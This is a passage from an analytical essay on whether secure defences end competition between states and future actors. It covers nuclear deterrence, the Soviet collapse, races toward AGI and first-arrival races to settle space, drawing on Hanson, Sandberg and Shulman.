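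Retaliation doesn't fit the defence-ratio model well, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the attacker's, and therefore on its allies and the size of its economy. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. It needs only enough weapons for some to survive an attack and reach a city. On this account, economic decline by itself may never make a nuclear state conquerable.

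The number of weapons a state needs still depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose a state has 50 warheads and each has a 5 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack and reaching its target. If these chances are independent, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If the attacker's sensors and missiles improve until each warhead has only a 1 per cent chance, the figure falls to 39 per cent, and the state would need about 255 warheads to bring it back to 92 per cent. It could also hide its warheads better, which might be cheaper. It might not need to do either, since a 39 per cent chance of losing a city might still deter the attacker.

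Jervis and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected secure retaliatory forces to reduce competition. Once a state can destroy its rival even after the worst possible attack, additional warheads on either side change nothing, so the state can stop counting them. Yet the American stockpile grew to about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet one to about 40,000 in 1986. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense had calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Doubling the number would have destroyed hardly any more industry. Jervis knew that governments weren't behaving as his theory recommended and thought they were making a mistake.

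Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), think the governments had good reasons to keep competing. A state needs a large and varied arsenal before it can be confident of retaliating, and a rival can later undo that confidence by improving its accuracy and intelligence-gathering. The US Navy, for instance, put great effort into tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were supposed to be the safest part of the Soviet arsenal. Nuclear threats are also less believable when a state makes them to protect an ally or a small piece of territory, so states went on competing over allies, bases and conventional forces. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Nuclear Bubble* draws the lesson that economic strength still matters, because a poor state can't pay for an arsenal that would survive an attack. But North Korea's example suggests that some very poor states can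 afford one, at least if they are willing to impose the cost on their people.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) focuses on the later Cold War. American leaders doubted that mutual vulnerability would last, and they believed that their country's lead in technology would help it compete on the quality of weapons. The competition continued after a 1972 arms control agreement capped the number of missile launchers, as both sides put several warheads on each missile. Thomas Mahnken, in his introduction to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, sees a gap between the theory of mutual destruction and what the two governments did.

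Critics of these books accept that competition continued, but doubt that this shows nuclear weapons are like any others. *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), a review of Lieber and Press, argues that nuclear weapons alter warfare because they could end civilisation and expose both sides to the same risk. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), which reviews both books and two more, points out that fear of accidental escalation still restrained the superpowers. It also argues that some nuclear states face less competitive pressure than others, and so compete less. China kept only a few hundred warheads for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands. It has since expanded its arsenal considerably, as Lieber and Press would expect of a state that no longer trusts a small arsenal.

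Military services and arms manufacturers also benefited from large orders, so some of the 70,000 warheads were probably built for reasons that had little to do with strategy. But if Lieber and Press's argument is even partly right, a secure actor has to keep renewing its defences. This need not take much of its income if it only wants to be left alone.

### The Soviet Union's defeat without invasion

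The Soviet Union is the main example of a well-defended power that lost a long competition. Nobody invaded it after 1945, and its nuclear forces were still intact when it broke up in 1991.

The Soviet Union's defence burden was very high, but nobody knows the exact figure, because budgets were secret and planners set the prices. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put military spending at 6 to 8 per cent of Soviet output until 1976, then roughly doubled its estimate after finding that Soviet weapons cost far more to make than it had assumed. For the mid-1980s it estimated 15 to 17 per cent, and some outside analysts thought the true figure was 25 per cent or more. The United States was spending about 6 per cent of its own output. Matching that spending would have taken 12 per cent of Soviet output if the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, and 18 per cent if it was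 a third of the size.

The Soviet Union could have prevented an invasion for much less than it spent on its military. Most of the money went on conventional forces, which it used to hold eastern Europe and prepare for a war there. It was trying to stay equal to a richer rival and its allies all over the world, which would have been expensive however little it needed to spend on defending itself.

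The defence-ratio model can't explain the Soviet collapse, which came long before the Soviet Union was too weak to defend itself. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, Soviet output fell from about 44 per cent of American output in 1975 to about 34 per cent in 1990. At the same percentage rate of decline, it would have taken another two centuries to fall to 1 per cent, the point at which a defender with a hundredfold advantage loses its security.

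CIA estimates show no surge in Soviet military spending in the early 1980s, so Ronald Reagan's arms build-up can't have ruined the Soviet Union simply by forcing it to spend more, as one popular explanation holds. Decades of heavy military spending are a more plausible cause. The economic historian Robert Allen argued that bad investments in old factories and mines helped to slow Soviet growth, and that the arms race also contributed by taking scientists and engineers away from civilian industry.

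The arms race plays a smaller part in other explanations. Central planning could build steelworks well but was bad at improving products, so growth was likely to slow once the country had moved most of its spare labour into industry. The price of oil, the main export, roughly halved in 1986. Yegor Gaidar, who later directed Russia's market reforms, thought the resulting shortage of foreign currency was decisive. The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks the system could have stagnated for much longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not tried to reform it. Gorbachev's reforms weakened the party that held the country together, and national movements in the republics then broke the country up.

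The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth connect these causes to competition. In their account, Soviet leaders saw that they were falling behind and could not afford their foreign policy, so they looked for a way out. Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry emphasise that nuclear weapons made retreat safe, because a government that could deter any invader no longer needed eastern Europe as a buffer. Strong defences may therefore have made it easier for the Soviet Union to stop competing.

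If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, the Soviet system ended mainly through conversion, as its own leaders compared it with the West's and lost confidence in it. The Soviet government had promised its people that socialism would overtake capitalism, so relative decline discredited it at home. A community content with less might not react this way. The example is therefore worrying mainly for actors whose people measure success by comparison with others.

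### Whether competition would still steer technology

Dafoe proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition explains why technology often seems to develop in a direction that nobody chose. A group can ignore a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage by adopting it, the group eventually has to adopt it too or lose resources to that rival. Dafoe calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism.

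He meant it to settle a dispute among scholars of technology. Those who study particular inventions closely tend to find people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, while those who study centuries tend to find steady trends that nobody controls. Dafoe thinks both can be right, because people choose freely in the short run within limits that competition enforces in the long run. Even rare wars can set these limits. He explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that groups can anticipate defeat and change before it happens, just as engineers use wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn from crashes.

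His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers, who governed for some 250 years, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how far Japan gave up firearms. In 1853 an American squadron arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded trade. Within about 15 years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could from the West. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea's protection had given Japan time to fall so far behind that the sea could no longer protect it. In the defence-ratio model, Japan had a high k until the steamship suddenly lowered it.

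Wiblin also asked whether the theory applied to present-day Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and presumably doesn't base its housing policy on fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a lot. But he thought it still mattered, because a claim that the country is losing ground to an adversary can persuade voters and politicians to accept reforms.

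Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested a similar idea on 20 important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states, and that changes in the distribution of power came before changes in adoption. They explain this with a model in which established firms pay the government to block a new technology and consumers reward it for allowing the technology in. The government also fears a dispute with another state, which it is more likely to lose if it is backward. The model measures the strength of this foreign pressure as

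τ = p / γ

where p is the probability of a dispute and γ is how widely states differ in power. A larger γ means that more disputes are between unequal states, and in those the weaker side simply gives way, whatever technology it has adopted.

If nobody could conquer or coerce anybody, both p and the pressure would be close to zero. Governments would then weigh only what domestic groups wanted, and would adopt new technology more slowly. That would benefit people who want to limit technology for the sake of safety or their values, but also firms that want to keep out better products. Some pressure would probably remain, because the model allows disputes to end in negotiation, and states could still quarrel over trade when force was useless. The data can't show how much would remain, since periods when power was widely spread also had more wars and more military spending.

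The economic half of Dafoe's mechanism works without conquest. Milner and Solstad cite research showing that firms in more competitive industries also adopt new technology faster, although firms don't invade each other. But a firm that falls far enough behind goes bankrupt, whereas a secure state that falls behind keeps its territory and gets a smaller share of world output. Its leaders may adopt a technology for economic gain or to avoid embarrassment, but economic competition can't force them to adopt it the way the steamships forced Japan.

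The need to maintain secure defences may bring back some of the pressure to compete. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the deepest military effects of technological change come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that AI will plausibly be another. Armies benefit most from these technologies when they can draw on a strong civilian industry that uses them. A state that kept AI out of its economy and allowed it only in its air defences might therefore lack the engineers, factories and suppliers to keep those defences modern. It would then need to import what it lacked, find allies, or relax some of its limits on AI.

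### Military spending on AI

Private investors put more than 48 billion dollars into defence companies in 2025, with large sums going to makers of AI and autonomous drones. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, gives this figure and reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised 7.7 billion dollars of venture capital between January and October, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. These sums include investment outside AI and exclude direct government spending on it. The largest American technology companies invested far more, over 300 billion dollars, in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. If Ding and Dafoe are right, that civilian investment may matter more for future military power than anything in the defence budget.

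The war in Ukraine is a major cause of the boom, because it showed how useful cheap drones and commercial technology are in battle. Defence budgets are high, so investors expect governments to buy what new companies make, and governments have made it easier for these companies to win contracts. AI developers that once avoided military work now seek it. Many governments also fear depending on American or Chinese suppliers for a vital technology, so they pay for domestic systems even when these are more expensive or less advanced.

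Secure defences would remove much of the reason for buying attack drones, since the drones would achieve nothing. Countries would still fear depending on suppliers, because a supplier can refuse to sell without attacking anyone. Bego expects that fear, along with closer ties between AI companies and armed forces, to increase distrust between countries and divide the industry into rival blocs. Governments in a world without conquest could still run expensive national AI programmes and justify them in the name of security.

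### Whether deterrence can stop a race to advanced AI

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence can't stop the United States and China from racing to build AGI. Whoever builds it first would gain nearly permanent supremacy. Even if both governments believe the technology is unsafe, each prefers to race at terrible odds, because a catastrophe would strike everyone but only the winner would gain that supremacy. The essay calls this situation the "suicide region".

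The argument depends on what happens to the loser. Suppose a government values keeping level with its rival at 50 and a catastrophe at zero, the rival is racing, and each racer has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the Lowy Institute's scenario, a catastrophe destroys both countries, and a country that stays out of the race loses everything even without one. Staying out is therefore worth nothing, while racing is worth something as long as there is any chance of survival. If both countries are secure, a catastrophe in the rival's country does not spread, and a government that stays out keeps what it has, which it values at 45. Racing is worth at most 25, so it stays out. It would race only if the risk were below 10 per cent. If it valued second place at 30, it would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent.

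So secure defences could end the suicidal form of the race, if AGI couldn't break them. Fearon argues that it couldn't, at least among nuclear powers. To escape retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once, which would take thousands of successful steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and choose its movements at random so that no intelligence could predict them. Against a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle warheads into the attacker's ports. Fearon also guesses that AGI would favour defence in conventional war, because an attacker has to cross open ground where better sensors can detect it.

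These arguments are strongest against the idea of a sudden military victory. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons or destroy trust within a society. If retaliatory forces became less secure, he expects that states would build more and better forces, at considerable cost and with some danger. During the Cold War, deterrence prevented the use of nuclear weapons, but governments still built tens of thousands of them. Deterrence might similarly leave an AI race that nobody could win by force but that still pushed companies and governments to take risks.

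Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that competition already leads AI companies to neglect safety and security, and that faster progress makes the consequences worse. He wants common safety standards that outsiders can verify. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. Such a race could reduce miscalculation between governments, but it wouldn't give developers any more time to check their systems.

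Governments also act on what they believe about their defences, as Karl Mueller points out in another chapter. A state could be perfectly safe and still race, or even attack first, because it feared that a rival was about to make its defences useless. Fearon counts the difficulty of testing in favour of deterrence, since an attacker can't be sure that a disarming strike would succeed. But the defender can't rehearse such a strike either, so it may never be sure that its defences are good enough to let it stop racing.

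## The race for resources nobody yet owns

Secure defences protect a farm, but they don't determine who gets the empty valley next to it. If the first family to settle the valley can defend it as easily as it could defend a farm, the family that arrives second gets nothing.

Strong defence therefore raises the reward for arriving first. Suppose the valley yields 1 unit of income a year, and settlers value income 1 per cent less for each year of waiting. If raiders have a 9 per cent chance of taking the valley each year, it is worth about 10 units to the first settler, and latecomers might still take it by raiding. If nobody can ever take it, it is worth about 100 units to the first settler and nothing to anyone else.

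Wiblin similarly argues that whoever takes a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a settlement phase lasting a few million years could decide who owns what for billions of years afterwards. The first such race might be for the sun's energy, nearly all of which is still unclaimed. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that whoever starts building a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, has a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. That date is speculative.

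### Hanson's model of settlers in a hurry

The economist Robin Hanson modelled a race of this kind in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). Ships, which he calls seeds, fly to "oases" such as stars. Each seed that lands grows into a colony, which uses up local resources to launch more seeds. The first seed to land at an oasis keeps it. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, because it is hard to police ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists are independent and varied enough in their values for selection to operate.

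The number of new oases that an average colony on the frontier settles is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. R grows the longer the colony waits, and A grows with the distance the seeds fly.

At the leading edge, G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, has to equal 1. If each colony founded two others, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still maintain their numbers despite the extra losses. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out. If a colony then launches a million seeds, on average 999,999 of them fail.

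Colonists would also devote enormous resources to making their ships sturdier. If one ship in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger per light year raises the odds to one in a million, so each sturdier ship is worth a million ordinary ones.

Colonists who fall behind and keep their ancestors' values spend what they have on catching up instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the tree trunks mostly untouched. The colonists leave some resources unused because taking a star apart, for instance, may be too slow to help them. He thought this might explain why astronomers see so many unused resources, since a wave of alien colonists could have passed through long ago without staying.

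In the 1998 paper, Hanson ignored differences in the resources needed to defend oases. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he explicitly assumed that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Colonists still race, because they are competing for oases that nobody has reached. Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

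When defence takes few resources, it does change what happens behind the frontier. A colony can leave a small part of its capital behind when it launches its seeds, and the colonists who stay can develop the oasis, resettle abandoned ones nearby and hold them all indefinitely. Leaving this capital behind slows the colony's descendants only slightly, so competition selects only weakly against doing so. In the long run, the frontier colonists who left somebody behind control the interior, and Hanson thinks their values could be fairly arbitrary.

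### How much speed burning buys

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, doubts that fast settlement has to waste much. He assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because the defenders could destroy whatever the invaders came for. He also assumes that settlers can convert matter entirely into energy. If they make a fraction f of their stock into probes and burn the rest to launch them, the probes travel at

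v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Burning half of the stock gives 87 per cent of the speed of light, burning 90 per cent gives 99.5, and burning 99 per cent gives 99.995. On a journey of a billion light years, going from 90 to 99 per cent saves about five million years, or half of one per cent of the travel time.

Few settlers would need to burn so much, because probes can be tiny compared with the resources available to launch them. By Sandberg's figures, the matter in one solar system could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 96 per cent of the speed of light. At some higher speed, collisions with dust and gas would destroy the probes, so extra energy would be useless.

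The distance of each jump also affects how strongly selection favours haste. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, so selection acts over many generations. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes launching probes directly at other galaxies, where each probe's descendants would spread among the stars. This would involve few generations, giving selection much less opportunity to favour hasty colonists.

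Even so, a small difference in speed can decide the whole contest between rivals who start in the same place. Sandberg shows that if each side can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to the same destinations slightly faster and take everything. An actor with 40 per cent of the solar system's resources might then get none of the stars instead of 40 per cent of them. Losing relative share could therefore seem harmless while everyone stayed at home but do great damage once the race began.

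A poorer group could still win if the richer one made a mistake. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80 per cent of the solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need about 360 years to fly there directly. But if the rival first gathers resources from nearby stars and then flies faster, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by doing the same.

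In Sandberg's analysis, the main remaining incentive for waste arises when both sides have reached the speed limit. Extra resources can't make a probe faster, but either side can use them to build more probes, each with some chance of reaching a place before somebody else does.

### Shulman's reply

In 2012, Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill the stars with people leading rich and happy lives, and the other only wants to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks they would be almost equally competitive, which is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to space. The first can race as hard as the second until it reaches the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start spending resources on happy lives.

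The only unavoidable handicap is carrying instructions for what to do afterwards. A probe would need huge stores of astronomical and technical data anyway, so the instructions might increase its data by only a billionth. They could even be just an order to wait for further messages. The probe's engines, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than its data, so Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. While the rivals travelled 10 billion light years, the first civilisation would travel 9,999,999,999.99 light years.

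Whether so small a lag matters depends on how far apart the civilisations start. Suppose they start D light years apart, travel at nearly the speed of light and never suffer an accidental delay. Each is closer to half of the distant targets. If one is slower by a fraction ε, it still reaches a share of the targets at distance L first, equal to

½ × (1 − εL/D)

as long as εL is smaller than D. With ε at a trillionth, L at 10 billion light years and D at 10, the slower civilisation gets 49.95 per cent. If ε were a billionth, it would get nothing at that distance and only about an eighth of everything closer. Accidents would soften this result, since random delays of a few thousand years would swamp a lag of ten.

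Shulman concedes that in an endless universe any handicap in speed would eventually be too much. Settlers slower by a trillionth would lag by a trillion light years after a trillion trillion light years, and faster settlers would long since have surrounded them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so settlers can only ever reach a limited region. Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light years, which is too short a distance for so small a difference in speed to add up to much.

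Good settlers would also burn resources for speed early on, whenever this increased the total they could later devote to happy lives. As the universe filled up, each gain in speed would win fewer new colonies, so the settlers could stop burning resources well before the end. They would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled.

The plan requires enormous patience. Hanson replied that it could work for a group that controlled a large share of the initial frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The probes' descendants would also have to keep the original instructions each time they were copied, and Shulman, like Bostrom, thinks error-checking can ensure this. Finally, settlers who stop to enjoy what they have must be able to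 defend it against those who don't stop, which defence dominance makes possible.

Like strategy-stealing in general, the plan doesn't help people who object to how the race itself is run. One reader worried that the probes might suffer along the way. Shulman thought this would change the total very little, because most of a probe would be fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation.

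Delay is a greater handicap than cargo. By the same formula, launching ten years late sets a civilisation back as much over 10 billion light years as travelling slower by one part in a billion. If the rivals start from the same solar system, any delay could be decisive. A society that debated for a century before launching anything would therefore give up far more than one whose probes carried its values as extra data. Waiting does no harm if later probes are fast enough to catch up, but this can happen only while technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

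### Settlers who want only to grow

Shulman describes settlers who copy their rivals' strategies and lose almost nothing by doing so. Carlsmith describes power-maximisers who would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. They are harder to copy because their advantage comes from destroying what others want to keep.

A toy model from an online discussion of the strategy-stealing assumption helps show when this matters. Two settlers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each burns some of what it owns, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If both want to own as much as possible at the end, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and finishes with three-quarters of one. Each could have finished with a whole galaxy if they had agreed to burn nothing.

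Now suppose one of them is a power-maximiser and burns its entire half. The other does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy. It ends up with 0.59, while the power-maximiser gets 0.71, all of it in the new galaxy. But if the unclaimed territory is two galaxies or more, the settler who wants to keep things also gains by burning everything it has, and the two divide the new territory evenly. So the power-maximiser has an advantage only near the end, when there is little left to win. This supports Shulman, although by then both sides may have burned a great deal.

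Two settlers who both want to keep galaxies could agree not to burn them, but a power-maximiser has no such reason to agree. If it wanted control, others might persuade it by offering it territory, but this wouldn't work if it wanted speed for its own sake.

In the toy model, burning more resources wins more, an assumption that participants in the discussion disputed. One thought that a tiny fraction of a settler's resources could be enough to send an absurd number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would gain nothing. Another replied that settlers could use the extra resources for more colony ships and escorts. Sandberg's work supports the first view about speed, but his lottery tickets give some support to the second. Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics.

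### Whether space favours defence

All of this assumes that settlers can hold what they reach. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), who notes that he is not a physicist, tested this assumption by imagining a war between two technologically mature galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. He concludes that the defender would have a strong advantage.

An attacker could fire lasers powerful enough to vaporise the Earth in microseconds, and they would arrive without warning. But when they arrived, the attacker's information about its targets would be five million years old. Lasers could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but they would almost always miss small habitats that changed course at random. Projectiles could steer towards such habitats, but they travel slower than light, so the defender might have up to a quarter of a million years' warning and would only need to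 nudge them off course. Invasion ships would have to brake on arrival, which would make them conspicuous for thousands of years.

This safety requires a defender to give up the efficient structures it could have built around stars. Millidge also makes exceptions for attackers who hate the defender enough to accept a loss, and for young civilisations that haven't prepared. The second exception matters in a race because every settler is unprepared when it lands. The resources therefore go to whoever arrives early enough to build defences before the next ship comes.

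Replies to Carlsmith's talk dispute the same question. One commenter put the chance that space favours defence at about 80 per cent, because anything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach in time. On that view, doing nothing about power-maximisers would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

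The same commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that somebody could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Another reader objected that this contradicts the claim that defence wins. The commenter replied that "defence" meant keeping others from taking one's resources, and that vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. That is a fair answer about conquest, but actors whom anyone could destroy in this way would not be secure. The percentages in this exchange are personal guesses, not based on a model.

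### Orbits, lunar ridges and the seabed

Countries already compete for unowned resources without fighting over them, and the rules differ in how much they reward arriving first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space as territory. Governments register satellites' radio frequencies and associated orbits with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. In most frequency bands, the first to file has priority, and later operators must avoid interfering with its signals.

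Filing is much cheaper than launching, so the rule encourages a race to file. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. To discourage hoarding, the ITU requires operators to start using a frequency within seven years. Under rules adopted in 2019, a large constellation must then have a tenth of its satellites in orbit within two more years, half within five and all of them within seven. These deadlines limit empty claims but reward companies that can launch quickly.

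In some radio frequency bands, governments have ended the race by dividing the resource in advance. Each country has reserved capacity in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over the same spot on the ground. A country keeps its reserved capacity even if it can't launch a satellite for decades.

On the Moon, a few ridges near the south pole get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to dark craters that probably contain ice. No one is allowed to own the ridges. But a 2015 American law lets US citizens own what they extract in space, and the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020, provide for "safety zones" around each signatory's operations. Other signatories are supposed to give notice and coordinate before entering. A safety zone is temporary and does not confer ownership, but on a ridge with room for only a few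 solar arrays, the first arrival might get most of the benefits of ownership. China and Russia have not joined the accords.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats minerals on the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, as the common heritage of mankind. To explore or mine there, companies need a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. An applicant for a new area of metal-bearing nodules generally has to propose a site large enough for two mines of equal estimated value, and the Authority can reserve either half for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. The applicant doesn't know which half it will lose, so it has little reason to make one worse than the other.

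The United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025 its president ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within days. The Authority had not yet agreed on its own rules for commercial mining. A system that shares out a resource in advance can therefore lose control of it if a powerful country stays outside and the members take too long to agree on rules.

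### Assigning property before the race

If everyone knew in advance who owned each galaxy, and respected that ownership, nobody would gain by burning resources to get there first. In the toy model, each of the two equal settlers would be a quarter of a galaxy better off. But strong defence protects whoever holds a galaxy, so a settler who lands on somebody else's and fortifies it is as secure as the rightful owner would have been.

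Hanson discussed the problem with Wei Dai on a mailing list in March 1998. He called settlers who slip ahead of the permitted wave "sooners", after the people who entered Oklahoma before the official start of the 1889 land run. Property rights that had any effect would slow colonisation, so a sooner could pull ahead by ignoring them. Hanson thought the resources needed to catch a sooner would then rise roughly exponentially with its lead.

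Enforcement is easier near the start of space settlement. Hanson argued in a 2008 essay that while the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun anyone who leaves early. If the actors are secure from attack, later expeditions could still do this without violence by overtaking the earlier ones. A ship that leaves for a star 100 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light needs 1,000 years to arrive. One that leaves 700 years later at half the speed of light gets there a century before it. Once technology stops improving, this means of enforcement disappears. Sandberg similarly warns that settlers can't enforce coordination over large distances, and that bad ground rules, or none, could lead to major waste.

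Partial agreements might help. Wei Dai suggested that if large regions coordinated internally, the pressure for speed would apply only at their borders, and their interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted this would last long.

The parties would also have to agree on the shares. An actor rich enough to win every race has little reason to accept an equal division, though it might give up something to avoid the expense of racing. And if shares depended on wealth, population or the date of a claim, actors would compete on those instead, as they do when they file for satellites they may never build.

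The rules for orbits work fairly well even though the ITU cannot force anyone to follow them. Satellite operators earn their money from customers on the ground, where governments can refuse to license them, and a seabed miner needs a port and buyers. A self-sufficient settler in another galaxy needs nothing from the people whose claim it has ignored. Rules for settling other galaxies would therefore have to take effect before launch, for instance by letting rivals check that each other's probes are instructed to stay out of places that belong to someone else.

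## Whether falling behind harms an actor whose holdings are safe

Suppose a restrained bloc's share of the world's wealth falls a hundredfold, from 90 per cent to 0.9 per cent, while total wealth grows a thousandfold. If the total was 100 units at the start, the bloc's wealth grows tenfold, from 90 units to 900, and nobody has taken anything from it.

An actor that falls behind but keeps its holdings has been outcompeted only in the relative sense. Bostrom distinguishes this from being outcompeted in the absolute sense, where slower growers lose what they hold and die out. He doubts that slower growers could defend their property in the long run. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that the slower growers would have put to better use.

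This is a loss compared with what might have been, so its size depends on where the rivals' wealth came from. If they got rich by claiming stars that the bloc would have reached later, the bloc has lost the use of those stars. But it loses nothing if their wealth came from inventing things it would never have invented, and it may gain by trading with them. Bostrom, who wants to maximise the total resources of those who live worthwhile lives, accepts that rivals could reduce this group's share of all resources and still benefit it by enlarging the total. His example of such rivals is robots that own property but have no feelings.

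### What the missing share was for

Even a real loss of opportunity may matter little to an actor that already has nearly everything it wants. The table compares what the bloc gets in the opening example with what it would have got by keeping its share, for three ways in which value might depend on holdings:

| How value depends on holdings | At the start | Share falls, holdings grow 10-fold | Share kept, holdings grow 1,000-fold |
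|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One more unit for every tenfold increase | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rising towards a ceiling of 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The last row uses the formula x/(1 + x), where x is the bloc's holdings as a multiple of what it started with. In every row, the bloc ends up better off than it started. If value is proportional to holdings, it gets a hundredth of the value it could have had, but if value has a ceiling, it gets about nine-tenths.

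The first row describes someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, since twice the resources can support twice as many. The last describes a community that wants its own towns, language and weekly day of rest. A fourth kind of actor cares about its rank. A falling share harms it whatever happens to its holdings, and no defence can prevent this harm.

In *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) ask how these differences affect the value of the whole future. On an unbounded view, value can rise without limit, and in the most plausible versions it rises in proportion to the resources people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value if nobody used the other galaxies for anything especially good. On a bounded view, value approaches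 a ceiling, and a small society might get close to it.

To illustrate the difference, they consider a "common-sense utopia", a society free of today's worst flaws and rich in the things people now want, but confined to our solar system. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, they give this utopia an illustrative score of 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded one. A secure actor that kept the solar system and lost everything else would have failed almost completely on the unbounded view but done well on the bounded one.

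Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many plausible bounded views are so easily satisfied. If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, even a flattening curve is almost straight, so each additional galaxy is worth about as much as the last. The ceiling matters only if it applies to the value humanity adds, and they think such views have serious problems.

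Another difficulty is that someone with a bounded view can do without more stars but may still have to care what happens on them, depending on how the view counts bad things. Suppose it sets equal limits on the good and the bad and then adds the two, and that one star system of good things is enough to get halfway to the limit. If a civilisation spread over all 10²² stars within reach, and one part in 10²² of its resources caused suffering, it would contain a star system's worth of bad things. These would cancel at least half of the achievable value, however good the rest was.

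These objections apply to bounded views as theories of what would be best for the universe, and a village that wants to remain a village isn't proposing such a theory. The reply that a secure actor can live well with less is therefore strongest for groups whose aims concern their own members, and weakest for those who want to improve the distant future. People unsure which kind of aim they have can't simply average the scores of the different views. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the result varies greatly with how one compares the stakes between views, and they consider the most obvious method arbitrary.

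### How a safe owner can become poorer

The opening example assumes that ten times the wealth buys ten times as much. That is roughly true of things factories can make more of, but not of things in fixed supply. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, each buyer gets a share of the land equal to its share of the wealth. If a group rents all its land and its share of wealth falls a hundredfold, it can then afford only a hundredth of the land it used to occupy, even though it can buy ten times as many machines.

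A group that owns its land avoids being priced out, and rising land prices even make it richer. Similarly, a town with its own solar panels can ignore the price of electricity, while a town that buys its power may be unable to outbid a data centre. The danger also depends on how easily rivals can get more resources elsewhere. If they can build solar collectors in space, they may not need to compete for energy on Earth.

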